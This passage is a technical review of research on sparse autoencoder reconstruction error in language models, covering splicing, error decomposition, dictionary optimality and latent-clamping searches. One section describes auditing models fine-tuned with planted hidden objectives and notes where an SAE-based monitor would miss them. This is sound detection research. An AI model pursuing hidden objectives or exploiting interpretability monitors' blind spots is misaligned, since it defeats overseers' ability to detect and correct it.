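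A perturbation that preserves an SAE's latents has a large effect only where the model's plateau ends before the code changes. The previous section showed how far an activation can move before an inactive latent crosses its threshold. If the model's output is also insensitive to changes of that size in that direction, the code omits nothing that the model uses. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs*, report that the stable regions around activations appear much larger than the regions within which the model's MLPs are linear. They do not compare the stable regions with those of an SAE encoder.

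Plateaus are not peculiar to GPT-2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found them in six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They rotated activations toward one direction, toward another, and toward mixtures of the two, and recorded how far each rotation had to go before a late layer changed by a set amount. If a and b are the two components of the perturbation, each divided by the amount needed in that direction alone, the boundary roughly follows

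|a|^p + |b|^p = 1

At p = 2 the boundary is a circle, so an even mixture must be as long as a perturbation in either direction alone to reach it. At a higher p the mixture must be longer, which means the model is especially sensitive to the two original directions. In Gemma 2 9B, the mean exponent was 2.42 for directions that separate pairs of contrasting prompts and 2.28 for the decoder directions of frequently active Gemma Scope latents. It was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for averaged differences between unrelated real activations. The other five models gave similar results for the contrasting prompts, but the SAE result comes from Gemma 2 9B alone.

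At p = 2.28, an even mixture of two latents must be only about 4 percent longer than a change along one of them to have the same effect. If the same rule held for an even mixture of 100 latents, it would have to be about 33 percent longer. An error that contains one missing feature could then do more damage than an equally long error spread thinly over many, so the length of the error is an unreliable guide to what the SAE has missed.

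Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might arise because the model has learned to pull any slightly unusual activation back toward the usual ones, rather than from error correction. Under either mechanism, a small reconstruction error in the splicing experiments can contain real information and still have almost no effect on the output.

### SAEs trained on the model's output

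Unlike ordinary SAE training, end-to-end training minimizes the KL divergence between the original model's output and the spliced model's output. One variant also penalizes differences in later layers' activations, so that the spliced model computes its output in a similar way to the original.

Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the error vectors of ordinary and end-to-end SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence stayed close to the matched baseline at every length. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. By comparison, the average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82.

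The training should produce the low stretch, since an end-to-end SAE can leave a large error as long as it has little effect on the output. The steep rise suggests that the error lies in directions with an unusually long plateau, where a larger change would greatly affect the output, rather than in directions that don't affect the output at all. A good splicing score for such an SAE therefore shows that its reconstructions largely preserve the output, but not that everything its latents leave out is irrelevant to the output.

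At similar sparsity, perturbations along the basic end-to-end SAE's decoder directions changed the output less than perturbations along the ordinary SAE's. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that the end-to-end directions may be spread more evenly across activation space, including parts that matter less to the model.

Part of the damage from ordinary SAEs is easy to repair. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added the KL divergence to the objective only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This reduced the extra loss from splicing by 20 to 50 percent. Training small adapters instead gave similar gains, but the gains did not add up when the methods were combined, so Karvonen suspects that the methods all correct the same simple fault. A good part of the original damage probably came from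 how the SAE rebuilt x from latents it already had, since so brief an adjustment seems unlikely to have supplied hundreds of missing features. Karvonen's result does not explain the remaining 50 to 80 percent of the extra loss.

### Synthetic activations built from latents

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether a vector built from latents alone affects the model as a real activation does. It should if latents capture what matters in an activation.

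They took layer 1 activations from GPT-2 small at the last token of 10-token prompts and moved each one toward a target in 100 steps of length 0.5. At every step they measured how far the final-layer activation had moved, and they recorded the step at which it was changing fastest. This step comes earlier when the target is a real activation than when it is a random one.

Giglemiani and colleagues made some of the targets synthetically. In the simpler method, they replaced each active latent of a real activation with another that fires about equally often, and kept the original latent's value. In the structured method, they also copied the angles between the strongest latent and the others. They ran 1,000 perturbations toward each type of target and used SAE reconstructions of real activations in a separate comparison.

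| Target | Mean step of fastest change | Difference from real activations (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| SAE reconstruction of a real activation | 41.5 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic, structured | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic, simple | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random, matched mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The last column gives the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of steps. Reconstructions were almost indistinguishable from real activations on this test, even though they lack the error. Activations built from arbitrary combinations of latents differed much more from real ones, so most of the difference between synthetic and real activations came from which latents occurred together rather than from the missing error.

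Synthetic and real activations differed more clearly in their plateaus, which were less pronounced around synthetic activations. Even the structured recipe did no better than random starting points. Reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus. When Giglemiani and colleagues divided the path to the target into 100 equal steps, the change came slightly later for reconstructions (step 53.3 against 51.6), which they took as a sign that some information had been lost.

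These results are evidence against the idea that a reconstruction is entirely unlike the activations the model normally processes. However, they come from one early layer, and they show when moving toward x_hat changes the output, not whether the model gives the same answer at x_hat as at x. Moving toward two different targets can change the output at the same step and still lead to different predictions.

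Newer models may react more strongly to unnatural activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares real activations of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with random ones that have the same mean and covariance. Real activations generally grow in length as they pass through a block of layers, while the random ones often shrink. At the layers where growth best separated the two, a real activation grew more than a random one at least 96 percent of the time. Over several layers, the random activations began to behave more like real ones.

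Matching the covariance therefore does not make an activation natural. This is less of a problem for Lee and Heimersheim's baseline, because they add a matched random difference to a real activation, and differences between real activations gave nearly the same result in GPT-2 small. A replication on a newer model would still be better with real differences, and could also apply the growth test to the reconstructions.

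### Lost information or an unfamiliar state

Splicing shows that the error affects the output, but not why. The error may carry information about the current text that later layers use, or the model may work badly without it because removing it produces states that never occur in ordinary use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats random directions of matched length as only one of several controls, which also include replacement values that occur naturally.

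*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much a natural choice of replacement can change an experiment's conclusion. The experimenters replaced each activation's coefficient along the first principal component, the direction in which a layer's activations vary most. In one condition they used the coefficient's overall average, and in another they used its average at the same token position. Neither average contains information about the particular text. The table gives the prediction loss for five of the eight models.

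| Model | Unedited | Overall average | Position average | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 3.938 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.599 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 | 2.759 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 2.969 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.585 |

In Llama, using the coefficient's overall average raised the loss by 2.01, while using its average at each position eliminated the increase. The model therefore needed only a typical value for the position, though the first result alone could have suggested that the direction carried vital information about the text. In Pythia-6.9B and Qwen, much of the increase remained with the position average, so these models depend on variation in the coefficient that position does not predict. Removing a random direction had almost no effect in any of the five models,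 which is an extreme case of the weakness in Gurnee's original baseline.

The same control would work for SAE errors. An experimenter could add the average error for each token position to x_hat. If that restored the output, it would suggest that the model needed only a standard offset, rather than the error specific to that input.

Splicing at several layers makes the problem worse, because every later SAE receives activations that the earlier splices have already altered. *ReSAE* (2026) uses linear regression to predict a later layer's activation from an earlier one, then trains the later SAE only on what the prediction misses. On Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, these SAEs explained less of the variance in their training targets than standard SAEs explained in theirs. But with several layers spliced at once, the models predicted text better with these SAEs than with standard ones. Some of the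 damage from standard SAEs thus depends on how errors combine across layers, which each SAE's separate reconstruction score does not measure.

An unfamiliar state is less of a concern when no deep network follows the splice. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) applies small SAEs to PatchCore, which detects defects in images by measuring how far their features are from those of normal images. With 64 latents, 4 of them active at a time, the reconstructions alone kept about 96 percent of the detector's original accuracy score on average across 40 categories. PatchCore scores images almost directly from their features, so the missing 4 percent is hard to attribute to later layers mishandling unfamiliar inputs. But a distance measure is much simpler than a language model, so this result is weak evidence of how much performance a language model would lose.

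Scrambling the code tests the part of the activation that the SAE does capture. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) keeps every active latent's value but assigns it to a different latent, using one fixed shuffle for all inputs. In GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, this substantially raised the loss from splicing. It therefore matters which latents hold the values, although a scrambled reconstruction is also a poor approximation of x and probably a more unusual activation than x_hat.

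None of these experiments tests sufficiency directly. Splicing shifts the activation by −e, and x_hat has the same code as x only if that shift meets both conditions in the previous section. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce either condition, so the encoder may well return a different code for x_hat. If it does, a difference between the original and spliced outputs does not refute sufficiency. A direct test would keep the code fixed and vary only the error. For example, an experimenter could replace e with the error from another input, check that the encoder still returns the same code, and then compare the outputs.

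## What the reconstruction error contains

A perturbation that preserves the latents changes only the part of the reconstruction error that the latents do not determine. Researchers have mostly analyzed the error to build better dictionaries, but their results also help show what this part might be.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a linear function of the activation x predicts the error. They used 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and scored it on about 97,000 others. The score, R², is the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for.

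One regression predicts the squared length of the error as a · x, where a is a fixed vector, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Another predicts the whole error vector as Bx, where B is a fixed matrix, with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72. Engels and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the regressions predict over 90 percent of the error's length and about half of the error vector. Shi and colleagues point out that the R² for the vector is an average over coordinates, in which a coordinate that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies widely, so "about half" may not be half of the error's total variance.

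The error's squared length is easy to predict from the activation if the error is a sum of nearly orthogonal features. Suppose the SAE misses two orthogonal features, which add vectors of length 3 and 2 when present. The error's squared length is then 0, 9, 4 or 13, depending on which features are present. Adding 3 times the activation's component along the first direction to 2 times its component along the second gives the same four numbers. Engels and colleagues therefore interpret the high scores as a sign that much of the error consists of ordinary features the SAE has not learned.

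Shrinkage alone does not explain the result for the error vector. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the original activations, and a matrix that only restored the lost length would score well. But its predictions would have a cosine similarity with x close to 1, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

When Bx predicts e well, the reconstruction x_hat = x − e is roughly x − Bx. Real activations then vary along any direction that B leaves nearly unchanged, while their reconstructions hardly do. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. This is an example on real text of the earlier case in which no latent aligns well with a direction. However, the regression describes averages, so some latents may still respond weakly to movement in those subspaces.

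Larger SAEs mostly have high reconstruction error on the same tokens as smaller ones. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well. The prediction got worse as the size difference grew, but remained good.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and e − Bx the nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied most closely, widening the dictionary at a fixed sparsity reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell a little.

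For the Gemma 2 9B SAEs, Shi and colleagues give the fitted share of unexplained variance as

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317

The reconstruction error is 31 percent for 16,384 latents and 22 percent for about a million. Each ninefold increase in the number of latents halves the part of the error above 18.6 percent. Shi and colleagues caution that the 18.6 percent figure is extrapolated beyond the widths measured, and that nobody has proved that some of the error is irreducible.

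To compare the two parts, Engels and colleagues chose an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each error. The new SAEs left 54 percent of the linear error and 59 percent of the nonlinear error unexplained. Latents trained on the linear error were about 5 percentage points more interpretable in an automated test, in which a language model uses a description of a latent to predict where it will fire. Both gaps are modest. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from x, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

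Both parts affect the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the extra prediction loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size.

"Nonlinear" describes how the nonlinear error varies across activations with different codes. A perturbation d that preserves the code changes the linear error by Bd and the nonlinear error by d − Bd, so it can lie in either part.

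Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the nonlinear error in two ways. They replaced the SAE's one-pass encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for a better code that uses the same decoder and the same number of active latents. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but hardly affected the nonlinear error. They also predicted the error from SAE reconstructions of the preceding model components, which accounted for 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. SAEs earlier in the model therefore capture a little of what a later one misses.

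### Features the dictionary has not learned

The simplest explanation of the error is that the dictionary needs more latents, or latents trained on other text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested this by freezing an SAE and training a second one on its errors in a single domain. The second SAE had only 1,024 latents, of which about 5 were active per token. Its output is added to the first reconstruction:

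x = x_hat + e_hat + e2

Here e_hat is the second SAE's reconstruction of the error, and e2 is what both SAEs miss.

| Text | Model | Variance explained, first SAE | Variance explained, both SAEs | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.571 | 0.716 | 34% |
| Chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.551 | 0.702 | 34% |
| Russian | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.455 | 0.725 | 50% |
| Russian | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.657 | 0.713 | 16% |
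| UN debates | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.693 | 0.774 | 26% |
| UN debates | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.668 | 0.756 | 27% |

The second SAE changed the explained variance on general text by less than 1 percent, so the new latents mostly responded to their own domain. On UN debates, their directions also resembled the first SAE's directions less than those learned by other adaptation methods did. These results are good evidence that the error contained features with no latent of their own in the first SAE. However, Koriagin and colleagues had trained the first Qwen SAE on English educational web pages, so the large gain on Russian text shows how much a dictionary misses outside its training data, and it may miss less on familiar text.

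*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained only on clinical text with Gemma Scope SAEs for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. We would expect this if the linear error consists largely of unlearned features, because a specialized dictionary has room for more of the features in its domain.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a boosting method in which each new SAE adds latents trained to reconstruct the error left by the previous ones. A sharper test of whether missing features account for the error would be to train the same extra latents on random vectors with the error's mean and covariance. If missing features do account for it, the extra latents should reconstruct the real error much better than the random vectors.

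### Errors that the autoencoder introduces

An SAE can also misrepresent features that it has learned. Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which is present on every input and does not fit in a few dimensions. The error then has three parts:

e = unlearned features + dense component + introduced error

The introduced error is the difference between the learned features' true contribution and the SAE's reconstruction of it. Shrinkage is one source. Engels and colleagues suggest that introduced error makes up most of the nonlinear error, which would explain why adding latents does not reduce the nonlinear error.

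They tested their method on artificial activations. They treated SAE reconstructions as activations whose features they knew, deleted some latents, and added noise to imitate the dense component and the introduced error. The estimated sizes of these two parts had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added. But when they built the activations from random directions instead, the method did not work as expected. Its estimates therefore depend on the model's real features resembling the latents that SAEs learn.

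The gradient pursuit results also count somewhat against this explanation. If poor encoding caused most of the nonlinear error, a better search for the code should have reduced that error substantially, but it did not. The decoder directions could still be the cause, since gradient pursuit does not change them.

A simple way to measure the error the SAE introduces is to feed its reconstruction, x_hat, back into it. Everything in x_hat comes from the SAE's own latents, so no feature is missing, and any error on this second pass comes from the SAE. If the second error is much smaller than the first, most of the first error probably has another source.

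Some of this error would be harmless to sufficiency. Shrinkage by a fixed factor, for example, depends only on the code.

### What an optimal dictionary leaves out

Even an SAE that trains perfectly leaves some content in the error, because its training objective rewards sparsity as well as accuracy. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, analyzes an ideal dictionary that minimizes the average over all inputs of

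‖x − x_hat‖² + 2λ × (sum of the latent values)

The decoder directions have length 1, and latent values can't be negative. The code can be any function of the input, so the limits of a one-pass encoder don't matter.

A short calculation shows when a new latent is worth its cost. Suppose that the dictionary leaves a remainder r on some input, and that someone adds a latent with direction u that fires on that input alone, with value a. The loss on that input changes by

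a² − 2a(u · r) + 2λa

This can be negative only if u · r is greater than λ. u · r is largest when u points along r, where it equals the length of r. So if the remainder is no longer than λ, no new latent can improve the loss. Dorrell shows that if a locally optimal dictionary meets this condition on every input, it is globally optimal and adding latents can't improve it. Anything the language model uses from such a short remainder stays outside the code.

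Real dictionaries are too narrow to get that far, so they leave out whole features. Dorrell derives a condition that any missing feature must satisfy at the optimum. Roughly, using an existing latent to cover part of the feature must increase the penalty by more than it reduces the reconstruction error. For a rare feature that occurs independently of the latents and adds a vector of length h, this means that its cosine similarity with each decoder direction is at most about λ/h. With λ = 0.5 and h = 2, the limit is 0.25.

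A feature that occurs only when a particular latent is already active generally can't stay in the reconstruction error. Dorrell's example is a dictionary with a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent. Every labrador is a dog, so the dictionary can adjust the "dog" latent to cover labradors without activating it on any new inputs. An optimal dictionary therefore incorporates the labrador direction into the "dog" latent, even if the two directions are orthogonal.

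The features that remain in the reconstruction error are those that vary while each latent is off and align poorly with every latent. Changes in these features are also the least likely to alter the latent activations, so better optimization of the same objective would not remove the conditions for latent-preserving perturbations.

Dorrell tested a related condition, on how latents may relate to each other, with an SAE for GPT-2 small. He found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text from the SAE's training dataset, but found some on code and on French and German Wikipedia. The clearest violations of the condition on the error came from code, where latents that respond to whitespace left out structure that the dictionary could usefully have captured. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for optimality. They also assume a penalty on the sum of latent values, so they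 apply only loosely to JumpReLU and TopK SAEs.

### Curved and dense structure

The values of some concepts form a curve rather than a straight line like a latent's direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama 3.1 8B's activations for days of the week, colors, temperatures and other concepts with a natural order. They found smooth, low-dimensional shapes, which they call manifolds. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the position on the curve affects the model's output.

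An SAE can represent a manifold with a few latents that together span the space containing it. It can also tile the manifold, so that each latent responds to one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five types with 64, 128 or 256 active latents and analyzed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. They then reconstructed each manifold using more and more latents. The reconstructions kept improving even when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the SAEs had spread the manifold over many partly redundant latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

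Tiling need not leave a large error. Suppose that a concept's values lie evenly on a circle, and that an SAE covers the circle with equally spaced latents, with only the nearest one active for each value. With 8 latents, the average squared error is 5.0 percent of the squared radius. With 16, it is 1.3 percent. As Shi and colleagues note, curvature alone does not establish a lower limit on the error.

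The same circle shows how tiling can give different activations the same code. With 8 latents, one of which points toward 0 degrees, the points at 20 and −20 degrees both activate only that latent, with a value of 0.94 (the cosine of 20 degrees). Their codes are identical, even though the model could treat the points as different temperatures or dates. If the two nearest latents were active, the code would distinguish the points. Dilution makes individual latents harder to interpret, but the overlap can make the whole code more complete.

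To test whether curvature accounts for the error, an experimenter could vary a concept's value within a fixed sentence and plot the error at each value. If latents tile the curve, the error should peak between the values that individual latents respond to most, and the peaks should shrink in a wider dictionary. A curved plot alone is ambiguous, because Prieto and colleagues, whose rival account Shi and colleagues cite, produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

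A dense component would be harder for a sparse dictionary to represent. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. According to the fitted exponents, making the dictionary ten times wider reduces the width-dependent error by about 9 percent on noise and 45 percent on real activations. A noise-like component in the activations could therefore explain why the error levels off as dictionaries grow. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can still cover a single dense direction with two latents that point in opposite directions.

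### Interactions between features

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that the error also contains the effects of combining features. For example, "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis". An SAE's decoder adds one fixed direction per latent, so it has no separate term for a combination.

Claflin trained a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B and added a network that predicts the SAE's error from its latent values. One part of the network is linear and computes a weighted sum of the latent values. The other part uses products of latent values, so a pair of latents contributes only when both are active:

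sum over pairs i < j of v_i v_j f_i f_j

Here f_i is the value of latent i, and v_i is a learned vector whose entries multiply those of v_j one by one.

When Claflin trained this network after the SAE, it removed 23 percent of the reconstruction error. Training the two together reduced the error to 0.162, which is 41.3 percent lower than the 0.275 of an ordinary SAE. Splicing the joint model's reconstructions into the language model also changed its output less, with a KL divergence 51.6 percent lower than for the ordinary SAE.

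Interactions account for little of this improvement. In Claflin's breakdown, the linear part alone reduced the divergence by 50.9 percent, the part with products by 8.6 percent, and the two together by 51.9 percent. An SAE's decoder already computes a weighted sum of latent values, so adding a second weighted sum is equivalent to changing the decoder. The large gain from the linear part therefore suggests that the ordinary SAE was poorly fitted.

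The small training set makes this more likely. Claflin used 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text from WikiText-103, while Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens. As a control, Claflin also trained a second SAE on the error and found no significant improvement. Koriagin and colleagues did find one, but they used a billion tokens per domain, and their text differed from the first SAE's training data.

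Claflin also looked for interactions in the model's behavior. Another SAE, trained on the network's internal values, had 7,500 latents, and Claflin selected the one that responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion. Changing this latent's value affected the model's scores for formal and emotional words, and the effect depended on the combination of the two properties (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence because it comes from one latent, selected from thousands, in one layer of one model. A better test of the explanation would first fit the best possible linear decoder and then measure how much adding the products improves reconstruction on new text.

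Products of latent values depend only on the code, so even strong evidence that the error contains such interactions would not show that the code is insufficient. If these products made up the whole error, no perturbation could turn one real activation into a different one without changing the latents.

### A second dictionary for the remainder

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, look for what is unusual about a model in the part of its activations that a shared dictionary fails to predict. They first train this dictionary, the atlas, on several language models at once, with a single code of 65,536 latents and a separate decoder for each model. To examine a new model, they run the same text through all the models, compute the atlas code from the original models' activations, and fit a linear decoder that predicts the new model's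 activations from that code. They then train a second SAE on the prediction error.

This remainder is larger than an ordinary SAE's because the atlas encoder never receives the new model's activations. The atlas left 59 percent of the variance unexplained for Mistral 7B and 73 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. When Wu and Che instead included Qwen among the original models, its figure was 53 percent.

The test of the method used versions of Mistral and Qwen fine-tuned to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The atlas code for a given text is the same before and after this fine-tuning, because it depends only on the other models. Any change in the fine-tuned model's activations must therefore appear in the remainder. In all six test runs, the latent that best separated the hidden objective from ordinary answers represented that objective. On Mistral, the highest-ranked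 latent representing the objective was 12th in an ordinary SAE trained on the model and 9th in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on a pair of models. Suppressing the top six directions in the remainder reduced the rate at which the models expressed the planted objectives from 100 percent to zero, and control answers remained free of them.

The method also found a difference that nobody had planted. Qwen's remainder contained latents for political themes such as emergency powers and media suspension during unrest. Suppressing the corresponding direction reduced refusals from 100 to 64 percent on one set of political prompts and law-and-order framing from 100 to 42 percent on another. It had almost no effect on 100 prompts about unrelated subjects. Wu and Che stress that this result describes Qwen relative to the four other models. If those models had shared the framing, the atlas could have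 represented it, and it would not have appeared in the remainder.

What counts as unexplained depends on which SAEs' latents the interpreter reads. For someone who reads the latents of both SAEs, only what both miss is unexplained. A monitor that reads only the first SAE's latents still misses the hidden objective, even if another researcher has identified it. Some error also remains when both SAEs are used. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiment on Russian text, the two SAEs together left more than a quarter of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained.

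## Searches that hold chosen latents fixed

Cui and colleagues use a more direct test than splicing, which removes the whole reconstruction error at once, or regressions, which describe what the error contains. They fix, or clamp, a few latents to suppress a behavior, then use an optimizer to look for a vector that restores the behavior when added to the residual stream.

### Handles and bottlenecks

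A set of latents is a causal handle if clamping it suppresses the behavior. It is a complete bottleneck if, in addition, no vector within the search's length limit can restore the behavior when added to the model's state while the latents stay clamped. The limit is needed because a long enough vector could overwrite the whole state, and then no set of latents would qualify as a complete bottleneck.

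The earlier example with three-entry activations shows the difference. The activation is (2, 1, 0) and the readout is (1, −1, −4), so the logit difference is 1 and the model picks A. Setting the first latent to zero leaves (0, 1, 0), with a logit difference of −1, and the model picks B. The first latent is therefore a handle. But at least two changes bring A back while that latent stays at zero:

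- Adding (0, −1.5, 0) switches the second latent off and raises the logit difference to 0.5.
- Adding (0, 0, −0.4) changes no latent at all and raises the logit difference to 0.6.

Either change shows that the first latent is not a complete bottleneck, but only the change to the third entry shows that the code as a whole is insufficient. The model originally picked A because of the first entry, and the third entry was zero, so even this change produces A in a new way rather than restoring what the clamp removed.

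### The search and its results

To clamp latents, Cui and colleagues edit the code, decode it and add back the original reconstruction error, so the clamped state differs from the original only by the decoder contributions that the edit changed. The search starts from the clamped state and follows the gradient of a loss that rewards the behavior the clamp suppressed. When all the clamped latents belong to one layer, the search can use the projection described earlier to avoid moving along their encoder directions. After the search, Cui and colleagues measure how far the clamped latents have moved. They count only cases in which the original model shows the behavior and the clamp suppresses it.

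One of their tasks is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the other name. Cui and colleagues clamped latents that contributed positively to this score, which turned it from positive to negative on 37 prompts. The search restored the correct name on all 37, with or without the projection. With the projection, only 1.6 percent of the clamped latents became active again, and in most cases none did.

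They also used a benchmark called targeted probe perturbation, in which probes identify classes of text, such as the profession described in a biography. Setting the latents associated with a class to zero should stop the probe from detecting that class. The search then looks for a perturbation that restores the probe's original output.

| Average over all target classes | Without projection | With projection |
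|---|---|---|
| Share of suppressed answers restored | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| Reactivation of clamped latents | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Drift of clamped latents from their set values | 0.094 | 0.039 |
| Share restored with no clamped latent reactivated | 0.103 | 0.680 |

Only about one success in eight left every clamped latent off without the projection, compared with about nine in ten with it. Most of the unconstrained searches had therefore partly undone the clamp, but few needed to do so to succeed. However, a probe's answer is weaker evidence than the model's answer, because the model may not use the information the probe reads.

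Some clamped latents reactivated, although the projection should keep their pre-activations exactly constant. A likely reason is that clamping subtracts a latent's decoder direction, while the encoder measures the state along a different direction. The encoder can therefore return a value above zero for the clamped state before the search begins.

In a safety-related setting, Cui and colleagues also traced how the successful perturbations worked. They found that almost all of the effect came through the reconstruction error and very little through other latents. They report no such breakdown for the name task or the probes, so latents outside the clamped set may have contributed to the effect there.

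### What the search leaves free

These results don't show that the whole code is insufficient, because all the latents outside the clamped set could change. The largest clamped set whose size Cui and colleagues report has 61 latents.

Their breakdown partly closes this gap. It encodes the state before and after the perturbation, decodes the difference between the codes, and subtracts the result from the perturbation. The remainder is the change in the error, which can be added to the clamped state by itself. But the encoder may give this new state a different code, because the subtraction doesn't enforce the conditions for preserving a code. Encoding the state again would show whether any latents had changed.

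The search can also undo part of the clamp despite the projection. Clamping a latent to zero removes its value times its decoder direction. The search cannot move along the latent's encoder direction, but it can move along the part of the decoder direction that is orthogonal to the encoder direction. If the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.7, that part has 71 percent of the decoder direction's length. The search could then add back much of what the clamp removed without changing the latent's value. The breakdown would attribute the effect to the error, even though the dictionary has a latent for the restored content and the fault would lie in how its encoder detects that content. Comparing the perturbation with the removed contributions would show how often this happens.

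### Recovering a behavior or writing it in

The optimizer searches for a vector that makes the model produce a specified answer, so the vector it finds may supply that answer itself. The word "recovery" may therefore be misleading, because it suggests that the clamped state still contained the answer.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, trained one vector for each sentence and added it to the middle layers of a frozen GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). The model then produced the chosen sentence almost perfectly. They had hypothesized that the model already encoded the information needed to generate the sentence. Consistent with this, shuffled or random sequences were harder to produce.

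Later work shows that explanation is insufficient. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector for each text so that a frozen model would reproduce the text from it. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of stories published after the model's release, and up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The model can't have stored a random sequence of words in advance, so the vector must have carried it, and that takes far more information than the one bit needed to choose between two names.

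*Progressive Cramming* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the model loses capabilities when such a vector replaces the text it encodes, so a model that produces the right output may not be back in its usual state.

An optimizer can also exploit parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave idle. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this on the same name task. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP layer so that copying an activation's value along it from one prompt to another would change the answer. This worked even though earlier research had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They explain that such a direction can be the sum of two others. Activations differ between the prompts along the first, but it has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but activations normally don't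 differ between the prompts along it. Copying the value along the sum changes the activation along both directions, which activates a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues argue that edits to the residual stream, where Cui and colleagues work, are less prone to this illusion. However, the edits Makelov and colleagues make copy values from real prompts, while a recovery search can use any vector within the length limit.

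*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such dormant routes hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models to test whether optimizers find them. The planted pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Liu and Chen then trained interventions to switch the gender of a pronoun without using the main directions that carry gender. For pathways that push individual neurons outside their normal range, the interventions still succeeded on 12 to 26 percent of examples in GPT-2, and the planted pathways supplied most of the decision margin in every success.

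Liu and Chen found no sign of such pathways in unmodified GPT-2 on the name task. When a few main directions were barred, interventions succeeded on 12 percent of examples, and none of the 210 successes depended on neurons leaving their normal range. This is some evidence that the successful interventions use GPT-2's ordinary computation. But when pathways that combine normal neuron values in an abnormal way were planted, the test detected at most 2.6 percent of the successes that used them. The experiment also used one trained direction for many prompts, which gives an optimizer less freedom than fitting a new vector to each prompt.

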